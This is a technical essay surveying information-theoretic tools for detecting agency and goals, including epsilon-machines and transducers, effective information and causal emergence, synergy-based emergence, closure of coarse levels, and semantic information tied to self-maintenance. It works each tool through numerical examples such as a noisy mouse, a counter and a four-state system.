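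These results concern predictions of the whole future. A smaller model may be enough to predict only the next output. Two of the counter's three causal states lead to a left, so merging them still gives perfect one-step predictions and reduces the entropy from 1.58 to 0.918 bits, but the merged state isn't enough to predict when the next right is due. The proofs also assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. A policy that is still learning breaks this assumption, because the same recent observations can produce different behaviour later.

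Shalizi and Crutchfield connect their work to Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it supports better predictions than chance. Dennett allowed a pattern to trade some accuracy for simplicity, and Shalizi and Crutchfield express this trade-off in terms of probabilities. The epsilon-machine is the most accurate option, and a one-state model that ignores the past is the simplest. Many models fall between the two, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. This matters for goal-based descriptions, which are usually useful because they are short, even though they predict imperfectly.

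### Systems with inputs

A policy responds to observations, so its history includes both inputs and outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield treat two such histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs:

P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′)

The resulting model is the epsilon-transducer. It has the same three properties as the epsilon-machine, and the proofs are nearly the same.

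The choice between the two constructions can change the result. The one-bit software note discussed earlier flips whenever the latest observation, a fair coin toss, is 1. Barnett and Crutchfield analyse the same rule as an example. With the observations as inputs and the notes as outputs, the channel has two causal states, because the next note depends on the present one, and its complexity is 1 bit. Someone who records only the notes sees a series of independent fair coin tosses, which has one causal state and a complexity of 0. Both models are correct and minimal, but the first describes how the notes respond to the observations, while the second describes the notes alone.

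A channel's causal states don't depend on which inputs it receives, but its statistical complexity does. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. Its two causal states correspond to the two possible values of the previous input. If the input is always 1, the channel stays in one state and its complexity is 0 bits. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, it spends half its time in each state and its complexity is 1 bit. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the highest complexity that any input process can produce. That gives each channel a single number, although the inputs that produce it may be nothing like those a deployed system receives.

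### Three models of one interaction

Barnett and Crutchfield suggested representing an agent and its environment as two transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. Baltieri and colleagues build on this with a canonical model for each channel. The environment model must predict observations under every future sequence of actions, and the agent model must predict actions under every future sequence of observations. The joint model covers only the behaviour the two actually produce together.

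The three models can differ greatly in size. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment contains a hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and the action "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent receives a report of the bit that is wrong with some fixed probability, here taken to be 0.2. The agent is a simple controller with three modes:

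- In mode α, it resets the bit and moves to β.
- In mode β, it holds. If the report is 1 it moves to γ, and if the report is 0 it returns to α.
- In mode γ, it holds once more and returns to α.

The environment model has infinitely many causal states. Suppose someone resets the bit and then holds it indefinitely, and every report is 1. Each report multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and so on. The probability p that the bit is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and so on. If the next action is hold, the next report is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives 0.5, 0.68, 0.765, 0.791 and so on towards 0.8. These predictions all differ, so each belongs to a different causal state.

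The agent model has only three causal states, one for each mode. After α the controller always holds, after γ it always resets, and after β its next action depends on the report.

The joint model has five causal states. The table lists each one with the share of time the combined system spends in it, calculated for an error rate of 0.2.

| Joint causal state | Probability that the bit is 1 | Share of time |
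|---|---|---|
| Mode α | Irrelevant, because a reset comes next | 0.400 |
| Mode β, after a report of 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Mode β, after a report of 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Mode γ, after reports of 1 and 1 | 0.941 | 0.136 |
| Mode γ, after reports of 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

These shares give a statistical complexity of 2.10 bits for the joint process and 1.52 bits for the agent. When the controller is in mode α, the probability that the bit is 1 ranges from 0.059 to 0.985, depending on the earlier reports. The environment model keeps these cases separate because the next action could be to hold the bit, while the joint model merges them because this controller always resets the bit in mode α.

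Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that the controller might take and sends all others to a failure state. In the example, it has six states, the five above plus the failure state. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, but not always the unrestricted one. The proof also works with agent and environment exchanged, so recordings of a deployed policy can establish at most how it responds to the sequences of observations that its environment produces. A look-up table that stored responses to only those sequences would produce the same recordings as the full network but have no response to any others. To distinguish the two, an assessor has to feed in chosen observations and measure the probabilities of the actions that follow.

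The causal states and the transitions between them are therefore canonical once someone has fixed the interface, the length of a time step, and which variables are inputs and which are outputs. To reduce the last choice, Barnett and Crutchfield suggest building a transducer for every division of the recorded variables into inputs and outputs, then selecting the best by prior knowledge or by a principle such as simplicity, though someone must still choose the principle.

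### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

A causal state is a class of histories, and it need not correspond to any state of the machinery. Barnett and Crutchfield show this with a channel that has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it is equally likely to move to A or B, whichever state it is in. It copies its input to its output, except when it moves from B to A, when it reverses the input.

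An observer who sees the inputs and outputs knows that the channel is in A immediately after a reversal. After n copies in a row, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability of a reversal at the next step is n/(2(n + 1)). For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. The values rise towards 1/2 and never repeat, so the channel has infinitely many causal states. The statistical complexity is still finite because long runs of copies are rare. It is about 2.71 bits, whereas the entropy of the two hidden states is 1 bit.

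The hidden states are independent tosses of a fair coin. If an observer could see them directly, their sequence would have one causal state and a complexity of 0. The visible record merges three of the four possible moves (A to A, A to B and B to B) into a single event, "copy". Discarding this detail raises the memory needed for prediction from 0 to 2.71 bits. An assessor who finds many causal states therefore can't infer that the system has a rich internal organisation, because the difficulty of prediction may come from what the chosen interface hides.

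### What the construction finds in the test cases

| Case | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, independent trials | 1 | 0 bits |
| Noisy wire | 1 | 0 bits |
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 bits |
| Rock | 1 | 0 bits |
| Counter | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Frozen network and look-up table | The same for both | The same for both |

The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whatever happened on earlier trials, so once we know where the cheese is, the mouse's history doesn't improve the prediction. The wire's history doesn't help either, and we can predict the thermostat's behaviour from the current temperature alone. If the thermostat switched the boiler on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, its behaviour between those temperatures would depend on whether the boiler was already on, and it would have two causal states.

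The network and the table share a model, but constructing it can show that the table is larger than necessary. If the network's action depends only on the latest observation, all the table's rows reduce to one causal state.

As a measure of agency, statistical complexity would rank the aimless counter above the mouse and the thermostat. Setting a minimum score would not help, because a process that repeats every p steps has a complexity of log₂ p, so a long enough pattern can exceed any threshold. The construction detects memory and structure, but identifying a goal requires a further criterion. For example, the reset-and-hold controller holds the bit for longer after a report of 1. It might do this because it values 1s, because it is checking a surprising report, or for no reason. All three interpretations fit the same three causal states and transitions.

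### Causal states as places to look for beliefs

Someone who accepts this conclusion can still argue that causal states are the right place to look for beliefs and goals, and the proof of minimality supports this argument. Any system that predicts a process optimally, whatever it is made of, must have internal states from which one can work out the causal state. The epsilon-machine therefore specifies in advance what an investigator should be able to find inside an optimal predictor. Baltieri and colleagues add that the investigator must first decide which channel a candidate belief concerns. Earlier work, including studies of transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly looked for states of the environment channel. With Baltieri and colleagues' agent and joint models, investigators can also look for what a system represents about its own behaviour or about the whole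 interaction.

The argument applies fully only to systems that predict optimally, and a policy can work without doing so. In mode β, the reset-and-hold controller does not store whether the last report was 0 or 1, although the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.2 after a 0 and 0.8 after a 1. In mode γ, it stores only that the latest report was 1, which supports a probability of 0.8, whereas the full record would support either 0.941 or 0.5. An investigator would therefore not find the environment's causal states inside this controller. The agent model correctly shows that only three distinctions affect the controller's behaviour, but it omits any internal state that never influences an action.

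Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, put causal states inside the agent. Their "cognitive agent" builds an epsilon-machine of its environment and uses it to interpret what it observes. They track quantities such as the agent's uncertainty from moment to moment. They show that these measurements have stable statistics when the environment does, under certain conditions, including that the agent observes through a window of finite length.

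On this account, what an observation means to an agent depends on the agent's model. An agent with the correct three-state model of the counter predicts every output with certainty, so its surprise is always exactly 0 bits. An agent that models the counter as a fair coin has exactly 1 bit of surprise at every output. Surprise therefore depends on both the agent and the environment.

This gives a precise account of something like belief, but not yet of agency. Crutchfield and Jurgens assume that the agent only observes and never changes its model, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to later work. Such an agent does not meet the condition that an agent be a source of action, and it cannot pursue a goal because it affects nothing. They also reserve "cognitive" for systems that do more than map inputs to outputs without memory. This would exclude the mouse, the only one of the simple test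 cases that most people would call an agent.

### Reconstruction from finite data

The theorems assume that the exact probabilities are known, but an assessor usually has only a finite record. Shalizi and Crutchfield noted that existing algorithms would recover the true epsilon-machine from unlimited data, but that nobody yet had a full theory of their errors on limited data. Barnett and Crutchfield point to a Bayesian method that calculates how probable each candidate machine is, even from a fairly short record. The method requires a list of candidates, either generated systematically or chosen for the problem.

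Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, sets out a procedure for estimating causal states that makes the necessary choices explicit. It converts the data into a small set of symbols, then chooses how many past symbols to consider, using a score that rewards accurate prediction and penalises extra parameters. For each history of that length, it estimates the probability of each next symbol, discarding histories that occur too rarely. It groups histories whose estimated probabilities differ by less than a set tolerance and treats each group as a causal state.

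The number of causal states the procedure finds can depend on the tolerance. In the channel with two hidden states, the probability of a reversal after a run of copies approaches 1/2 as the run gets longer, so all sufficiently long runs are indistinguishable within any tolerance above zero. The procedure therefore returns finitely many states for a process that has infinitely many, and a looser tolerance gives fewer.

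The choice of symbols also matters, and Garrone calls it "a modeling decision". Symbols that are too coarse hide dependence on the past, and symbols that are too fine can make noise look like structure. Garrone applied the procedure to simulated pairs of elderly people and their caregivers. When Garrone pooled all the pairs and coded the data coarsely, the process looked memoryless. Separate models for each pair showed some memory, particularly in a measure of the surroundings' walkability, which Garrone had coded by the order of successive values. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coding, because the variable and the level of analysis also changed.

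Many neural networks output action probabilities directly, so an assessor with access to those outputs does not have to estimate them from counts in a behavioural record. The number of possible histories is still a problem, and so is the requirement that equivalent histories give exactly the same predictions. A trained network's probabilities will rarely match exactly after different histories, so this requirement could put almost every history in its own class.

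A tiny change in the mouse's behaviour can raise its statistical complexity from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose it finds the cheese with probability 0.8 if the previous cheese was on the left and 0.801 if it was on the right. It now has two equally common causal states instead of one. Knowing which state it is in provides only about a millionth of a bit of information about whether it will find the cheese next time, and detecting the difference from behaviour alone would take roughly a million trials of each kind. Garrone's procedure measures the gap between two histories by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all outcomes, which here gives 0.002. The mouse therefore has one causal state and a complexity of 0 if the tolerance is above 0.002, but two states and a complexity of 1 bit if it is below.

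## Effective information and the search for a preferred scale

Causal states keep every difference that affects prediction, however small, so a change of 0.001 in the mouse's accuracy can double the number of states. A simpler description needs a rule for which differences to ignore. Effective information provides one by measuring how far a system's present state determines its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random. A coarse description can score higher than a detailed one. If one level of description scored highest under a rule that required no further choices, the system would have a preferred scale that didn't depend on who was studying it.

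### Effective information and causal emergence

Suppose a system has n states and we know the probability of moving from each to each. An experimenter puts the system in every state equally often and records what happens next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state X that the experimenter sets and the state X′ that follows:

EI = I(X; X′) = H(X′) − H(X′ | X), with each do(X = x) having probability 1/n

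The effective information (EI) of a system with n states is at most log₂ n. A system reaches this maximum when each state always leads to the same next state, and no two states share one. Noise lowers EI, and so does convergence, where several states lead to the same next state. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) separates these effects from the effect of size by writing EI as log₂ n × effectiveness, where effectiveness runs from 0 to 1. A light switch and its bulb have an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings that produces 256 levels of brightness also has an effectiveness of 1, but its EI is 8 bits.

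One of Hoel's examples has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three with equal probability. State 4 always leads back to itself. After a uniform intervention, each of the four states is equally likely to come next, so H(X′) is 2 bits. The next state is certain after state 4 and has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty after any of the others, an average of ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

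Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. If each is set half the time, the next state has 1 bit of entropy and the current state fully determines it, so EI is 1 bit. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi used the term "causal emergence" for cases where a coarser description has a higher EI. The amount of emergence is the difference, here 0.189 bits, and the preferred scale is the one with the highest EI.

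Hoel compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code. Someone who used the four states as symbols would have more symbols to choose from, but many would be garbled. Using only "merged" and "4" leaves two symbols but eliminates the errors, which more than makes up for having fewer symbols.

A coarser scale can also raise EI without noise. In a deterministic network of six AND gates that Hoel describes, EI rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits because many detailed states converge on the same next state. The counter's three causal states follow one another in a fixed cycle, with neither noise nor convergence, so its EI is already log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the maximum for three states, and merging any of them can only lower it.

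### The intervention distribution

The two scores in the four-state example come from different experiments. To set the merged state, an experimenter has to put the system in state 1, 2 or 3, and Hoel defines this intervention as an even average over the three. Setting the merged state half the time therefore means setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2.

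If we apply that same distribution to the detailed description, the next state also has probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.792 bits. Knowing the present state leaves an average uncertainty of ½ × 1.585 = 0.792 bits. The effective information of the detailed description is now 1.792 − 0.792 = 1 bit, equal to the merged value, so the emergence disappears.

| Interventions on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Detailed description | States 1–3 merged |
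|---|---|---|
| Uniform at each scale separately | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 at both scales | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 at both scales | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In this system, the information at either scale depends only on q, the probability of setting state 4, and equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The whole gain at the coarser scale comes from raising q from 1/4 to 1/2. More generally, merging states discards detail, which can never increase mutual information while the interventions stay the same, so the average EI can rise at a coarser scale only if the experimenter intervenes differently.

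The size of the gain also depends on how finely the modeller divides the noisy region into states. With seven noisy states instead of three, the EI of the detailed description is 0.54 bits, and with 1,023 it is 0.011 bits. The EI of the merged description is 1 bit in every case. Two modellers who study the same noisy region at different resolutions would therefore agree on the best description but disagree on how much causal emergence there is.

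*An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) extends EI to systems with continuous states, again using uniform interventions. No uniform distribution covers an unbounded range, so someone also has to set the limits, and EI depends on them. In the thermostat example, if the experimenter varies the room temperature uniformly between 10 and 30 °C, the boiler is on half the time and EI is 1 bit. Between 0 and 100 °C, the boiler is on a fifth of the time and EI is 0.722 bits. *Causal Geometry* (2020) keeps this dependence and treats the best causal model as a match between a system's behaviour and the interventions an experimenter can make.

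### Ambiguous interventions and extra causal power

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution comes from outside the system and that Hoel's averaging hides real differences between the states it merges. In the original four-state example the averaging is harmless, because states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically. Suppose instead that state 3 leads to each of the four states with probability 1/4, while the other rules stay the same. The detailed EI is 0.69 bits, and merging states 1 to 3 still raises it, to 0.79 bits. But setting the system to the merged state no longer has one definite effect. The probability that state 4 comes next is 0 if the experimenter uses state 1 or 2, and 1/4 if they use state 3. Averaging gives 1/12, which is right only if the experimenter chooses evenly among the three.

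Eberhardt and Lee's cholesterol example has the same structure. HDL and LDL have opposing effects on the heart, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind goes up. One of the paper's peer reviewers, in comments published with it, doubted that this was a problem for Hoel, because merging causes that counteract each other should lower EI, which counts against the merger. The four-state system partly supports this. If state 3 always led to state 4, merging states 1 to 3 would reduce EI from 1 bit to 0.46 bits, and the search would reject it. The search therefore tends to reject mergers that create large ambiguities, but it can accept mergers that create smaller ones, such as the one above.

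Eberhardt and Lee also show that merging states and then calculating two steps ahead can give a different result from calculating the two steps first and then merging. Take a countdown in which state 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to itself, and again merge the first three. If the system is equally likely to start in any of those three, it stays in the merged state for one step with probability 2/3, so the merged model gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for two steps. The detailed model gives 1/3, because only a system that starts in state 1 is still among the first three states after two steps. Maximising EI would not select this merger, which lowers EI from 1.5 bits to 0.46, but it can select mergers with smaller mismatches of the same kind.

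Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether a higher EI means that there is more causation at the coarse scale. Every intervention on the merged state is also an intervention on state 1, 2 or 3, and whatever follows at the coarse scale follows at the detailed scale too. Only our description of the system has changed. The bottom row of the table above illustrates this argument numerically, since both descriptions carry 1 bit when the interventions are held fixed.

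Dewhurst concludes that EI measures how informative a causal explanation is, but does not reveal new causal powers. He still thinks the measure is useful and connects it to Dennett's account of real patterns, which holds that there is an objective fact about which description captures a regularity most efficiently. This is enough for an assessor who wants to know where to intervene in a network, but it gives no reason to think the network itself uses the coarse description.

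### Hoel's replies

Hoel anticipated the complaint that experimenters impose the distribution. He suggested that nature may also intervene on a system with regular frequencies, and that some systems may be naturally coarse or detailed depending on what drives them. This makes the distribution a fact about the system's surroundings, so a network's preferred scale would depend on where its users deploy it.

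Hoel also relates EI to channel capacity, the most information that any distribution of inputs can send through a channel. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which depends only on its transition probabilities. Anyone who accepts the four states as given will get the same capacity, but it doesn't identify a scale, because different input distributions reach it. One sets states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2, which suggests merging states 1 to 3. Another sets states 1 and 4 half the time each, which suggests leaving states 2 and 3 out of the model. Hoel allows both kinds of simplification.

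Comolatti and Hoel (2025) compare the available distributions in *Consilience in Causation*. Using the observed distribution, which the system settles into by itself, can hide causation, even though this choice seems the least arbitrary. If the four-state system starts in state 4, it never leaves, so the observed states have no entropy and the mutual information is 0, although an intervention would show that the present state matters. Uniform interventions avoid this problem but give weight to remote possibilities. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as a cause just as much as your friend's. Restricting interventions to states close to the actual one excludes the Queen's failure, but someone has to choose how close those states must be.

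In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel tested a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and statistics on a 16-state system, under all three kinds of distribution. They found instances of causal emergence with every measure and concluded that it does not come from subjectivity in choosing a measure or a distribution. They report one exception, which is that average EI never rises at the coarse scale under the observed distribution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already made this point as a criticism of the theory.

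### Causal emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) rebuilds the theory on two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when the experimenter sets some other state. A description's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. In the original four-state example with uniform interventions, the detailed description averages 0.5 for sufficiency and 0.833 for necessity, so it scores 0.33. The merged description scores 1. If the interventions instead have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the detailed score rises to 0.6 and the merged score is still 1. Emergence, the difference between the two scores, therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.4, whereas with EI it disappeared.

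Hoel also gives an information-theoretic version of the score, which is the older theory's effectiveness (EI divided by log₂ n). In this version, the remaining emergence comes from a difference in capacity. When both descriptions receive the same interventions, both carry 1 bit, but the detailed one could carry 2 bits and the merged one only 1, so their effectiveness is 0.5 and 1, respectively. Someone who shares Dewhurst's view could call this a gain in efficiency. Hoel answers that measures of causation from many fields combine sufficiency and necessity, so a joint gain in the two is a gain in causation.

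The older theory selected a single best scale, while the new version follows a path of successive mergers from the most detailed description to a coarser one and measures the improvement from each step. The values below are for uniform interventions.

| Description | EI | Effectiveness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.811 bits | 0.406 | – |
| (1, 2), 3, 4 | 0.918 bits | 0.579 | 0.174 |
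| (1, 2, 3), 4 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.421 |

The total emergence is 0.594. Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path by their entropy, which he calls emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits, and it would be 0 if the whole gain came in one step.

This version also identifies emergence in some cases where the older one does not. For example, a system might have eight states in two groups of four, always staying in its current group but moving at random within it. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so nothing emerges under the older theory, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups.

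Causal emergence 2.0 therefore no longer rewards having more states, requires naming one winning scale, or relies on uniform interventions to find any emergence at all. In the published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) still recommends uniform interventions at every scale, arguing that an analysis of a light switch should not have to weight its positions by the number of atoms involved. The intervention distribution still affects the amount of emergence, as the fall from 0.67 to 0.4 shows.

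The total gain also depends on the starting states. With seven noisy states instead of three, the initial effectiveness is 0.18 and the total gain is 0.82, compared with 0.59 for three. Hoel chooses a path by finding the description with the highest score, preferring the most detailed one if several tie, and taking the longest path that leads to it. In the four-state example, three paths are equally long because the first merger can join any two of the three noisy states. These paths give the same gains by symmetry, but in a less regular system they may not, and Hoel acknowledges that the theory does not yet have a way to combine different paths.

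The method also discards coarse descriptions whose behaviour is inconsistent with the detailed one, which answers much of Eberhardt and Lee's objection about ambiguity. Checking every possible merger is impractical for large systems, so Hoel proposes shortcuts, such as stopping when further mergers bring negligible gains. The assessor again chooses the threshold for "negligible".

### Synergy between the parts

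Fernando Rosas and colleagues instead ask whether a whole predicts its future better than its parts do. A review of the field, *Emergence* (2025), describes it as an advantage that their definition doesn't depend on a method of coarse-graining. The definition builds on partial information decomposition, which Krakauer and colleagues also used, and especially on synergistic information, which is available only from several parts together.

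Their practical test concerns a feature V of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the basic version as

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′)

where Xᵢ is the present state of part i, and V′ is the feature's next value. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence, but a negative one does not rule it out.

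Suppose a system has two bits and V is their parity, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. At each step, the bits take new random values that keep the parity the same. The current parity perfectly predicts the next, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. Neither bit alone gives any information about the next parity, so Ψ is also 1 bit. The theory calls this causal decoupling, because the parity predicts its own future but nothing about the future of either bit alone.

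In this theory, downward causation occurs when the feature predicts the future of a part and the individual parts don't. The one-bit software note from the earlier examples meets this definition. Its next value is the parity of its current value and a random observation, so the parity provides 1 bit of information about the next value, while the current value and the observation separately provide none. A single XOR gate can therefore achieve the highest possible score for one bit, which suggests that downward causation in this sense is far more common than agency.

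*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews this family of measures. The fuller theory, integrated information decomposition, sorts information by how the parts hold it now and how they hold it at the next step. With two parts, the four possibilities at each time give 16 kinds of information. Synergy that remains synergy is causal decoupling, and synergy that becomes information about a single part is downward causation.

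The simple test is weak in large systems because it subtracts shared information once for every part that holds it. Suppose three parts each store a copy of the same coin toss and a private bit, and V consists of the coin and the parity of the private bits, both of which persist. I(V; V′) is 2 bits. Each part's copy of the coin provides 1 bit about the future, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1, although the parity is just as synergistic as before. Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back the information that all the parts share, multiplied by one less than the number of parts. This gives −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 bit, which is the correct amount.

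To make the correction, an assessor has to choose among many proposed functions for measuring shared information. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one part provides. For two unrelated bits that never change, with V consisting of both, the uncorrected Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0. Each bit provides 1 bit of information about V′, so their function counts 1 bit as shared and the corrected score is 1 bit of emergence. A function on which independent bits share nothing would give 0. Whether two rocks in unrelated places count as an emergent whole therefore depends on the function chosen. Sas and colleagues note that the functions tend to agree qualitatively in practice, and that theirs is well supported for systems with Gaussian statistics, which these bits don't have.

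Hoel mainly objects that mutual information depends on how varied the data are. In a ring of gates that each copy the previous one, every gate is sufficient and necessary for the next, yet the mutual information is 0 if all of them always start in the same state. Sas and colleagues likewise caution that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms.

### Closed levels

A coarse description of a system is closed if it works without the details beneath it. For example, when a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into three conditions on a coarse process Z derived from a detailed process X.

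Informational closure requires that Z's history predict its future as well as X's history does. Causal closure requires that interventions on Z be enough to control Z's future. To test this, Rosas and colleagues group the histories of X by what they predict about Z, then compare these groups with the causal states of Z, which come from Z's history alone. The two groupings match if the additional details in X make no difference. Computational closure requires that Z's epsilon-machine be a coarse-graining of X's, so that Z's computation is a simplified version of X's.

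The four states can be grouped in 15 ways. In six of these groupings, the current group determines the probabilities for the next group, whichever detailed state the system is in. These six are the grouping that keeps all four states separate, the three that merge two of the noisy states, the one that merges all three noisy states, and the one that merges all four states. An assessor can find all six from the transition probabilities alone, without choosing an intervention distribution or a redundancy function.

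A description can have a higher EI than another without being closed. In the altered example, where state 3 sometimes leads to state 4, merging states 1 to 3 gives the higher EI, 0.79 bits, but the result is not closed because the chance of reaching state 4 depends on which of the three states the system is in. Merging only states 1 and 2, which still behave identically, gives a closed description with an EI of 0.71 bits. An assessor concerned about ambiguous interventions has reason to prefer the closed description despite its lower EI.

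The drawback of this approach is that it rarely selects a single level. Rosas and colleagues show that computationally closed levels form a nested hierarchy, which they regard as a map of what a system computes at each scale. Hoel objects that closure identifies valid descriptions without measuring what any of them adds. For example, merging everything into one state is always valid but leaves nothing to explain. The two approaches can be combined reasonably well by using closure to list the acceptable levels and a causal score to rank them, but the ranking brings back the choices that closure avoided. Applying exact closure to a trained network also requires choosing a tolerance for small mismatches, just as causal states do.

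### From causal strength to goals

To find the mouse's effective information, an experimenter puts the cheese on the left or right at random and records the mouse's move. The cheese was already equally likely to be on either side, so the effective information equals the mutual information between cheese and move, 0.278 bits or 0.193 nats. The noisy wire has the same value, so intervening on the input does not distinguish the mouse from the wire.

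One advantage of intervention over passive observation is that the result doesn't depend on how often the cheese is on each side. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the observed mutual information between cheese and move falls to 0.105 bits, although the mouse is no worse at finding it. EI stays at 0.278 bits. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes EI as a property of the mechanism and not of the state.

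But nothing in the EI calculation represents success or failure. A second mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.278 bits, and one that always avoids it scores 1 bit, the same as one that always finds it. A system can also have the maximum effectiveness of 1 without pursuing a goal. The merged version of the four-state system does, although it has only two states and stays in whichever one it is in, and the same model fully describes a rock that could lie in either of two places.

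A high score means that, at some level of description, different states have reliable and distinct effects. This is useful for understanding or controlling a neural network, and Hoel suggests applying causal emergence 2.0 to deep networks for that purpose. Researchers have already measured causal emergence in reinforcement-learning agents. If the score between observations and actions is exactly 0 under uniform interventions, the system's actions don't depend on the observations, so it cannot be adapting to them.

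A score close to 0 is much harder to interpret. Suppose a policy takes the same action after all but one of 2²⁰ possible observations. Its EI is about 0.00002 bits, but the exception might be the situation in which its designers most need to know what it will do. Uniform interventions are particularly unhelpful for a network that takes images as input, because nearly all possible images are noise. An assessor can restrict the test to realistic images, which makes the score more relevant but also makes it depend on a judgment about what is realistic.

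Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that an agent must itself generate the coarse variables that matter and use them to regulate what it does next. They treat EI, downward causation and closure as indicators of such organisation, but point out that all three are probabilistic descriptions made from outside. Their example of such organisation is the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a rise in temperature by turning down its genes for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. Populations can evolve a weaker response when the two changes no longer occur together. EI could detect the temperature signal's reliable effect on the genes. But the response looks purposeful because it helps the bacterium survive, and survival does not appear in the transition probabilities from temperature to genes.

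## Self-maintenance and control as sources of a system's own goals

Transition probabilities contain no standard of success, so a test for goals has to get one from somewhere else. One proposal bases the standard on the system's own persistence, so whatever helps the system keep existing counts as success and whatever ends its existence counts as failure. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards food has a goal of its own because it will die without food, whether or not anyone is watching.

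### Semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turn this idea into a measurement in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. Much of the information a system shares with its surroundings may make no difference to its survival. They define semantic information as the part that the system needs to keep existing.

The calculation requires a viability function, V, which measures the extent to which the system still exists after a chosen time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, V = −H(X), where X is the system's state at time τ, because a living thing has vastly more ways of being dead than alive. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell. A system whose state has high entropy is therefore unlikely to be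 in the small set of states in which it still works.

The experimenter then proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the system from its usual starting conditions and record its viability after time τ.
2. Pair the system's starting states with environments at random, which removes all its information about its surroundings, and run it again. The viability lost is the value of the information.
3. Remove only part of the information, by merging some states of the environment so that the system cannot tell them apart. Among the mergers that leave viability unchanged, find the one that keeps the least mutual information. That amount is the semantic information.

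If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over a year, so a rock's information about its surroundings has almost no value. The same is true of a hurricane over an hour, as long as its new surroundings also have a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere. But a bird that remembers where it stored food would be more likely to die if we moved it to an unfamiliar forest.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent remembers exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food in its own location or an adjacent one, and it dies if it goes five steps without eating. Food in locations 2, 3 and 4 is already within reach, so the agent doesn't need to know which of the three has the food. Merging them leaves three cases with probabilities 1/5, 3/5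 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. Any further merger would sometimes make the agent starve, so the agent's semantic information is 1.37 bits. Without any information, it starves in roughly a quarter of runs. The model assigns death an entropy of 100 bits, and the value of the information is 22.1 bits.

Another version of the agent moves away from the food. It also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is −13.7 bits because the agent starves more often with the information than without it. The sign of the value therefore distinguishes seeking from avoiding, which effective information could not do. The method also distinguishes the mouse from the noisy wire, if the mouse needs the cheese. Scrambling the mouse's view of the cheese would shorten its life, while the wire lasts just as long whatever signal it carries.

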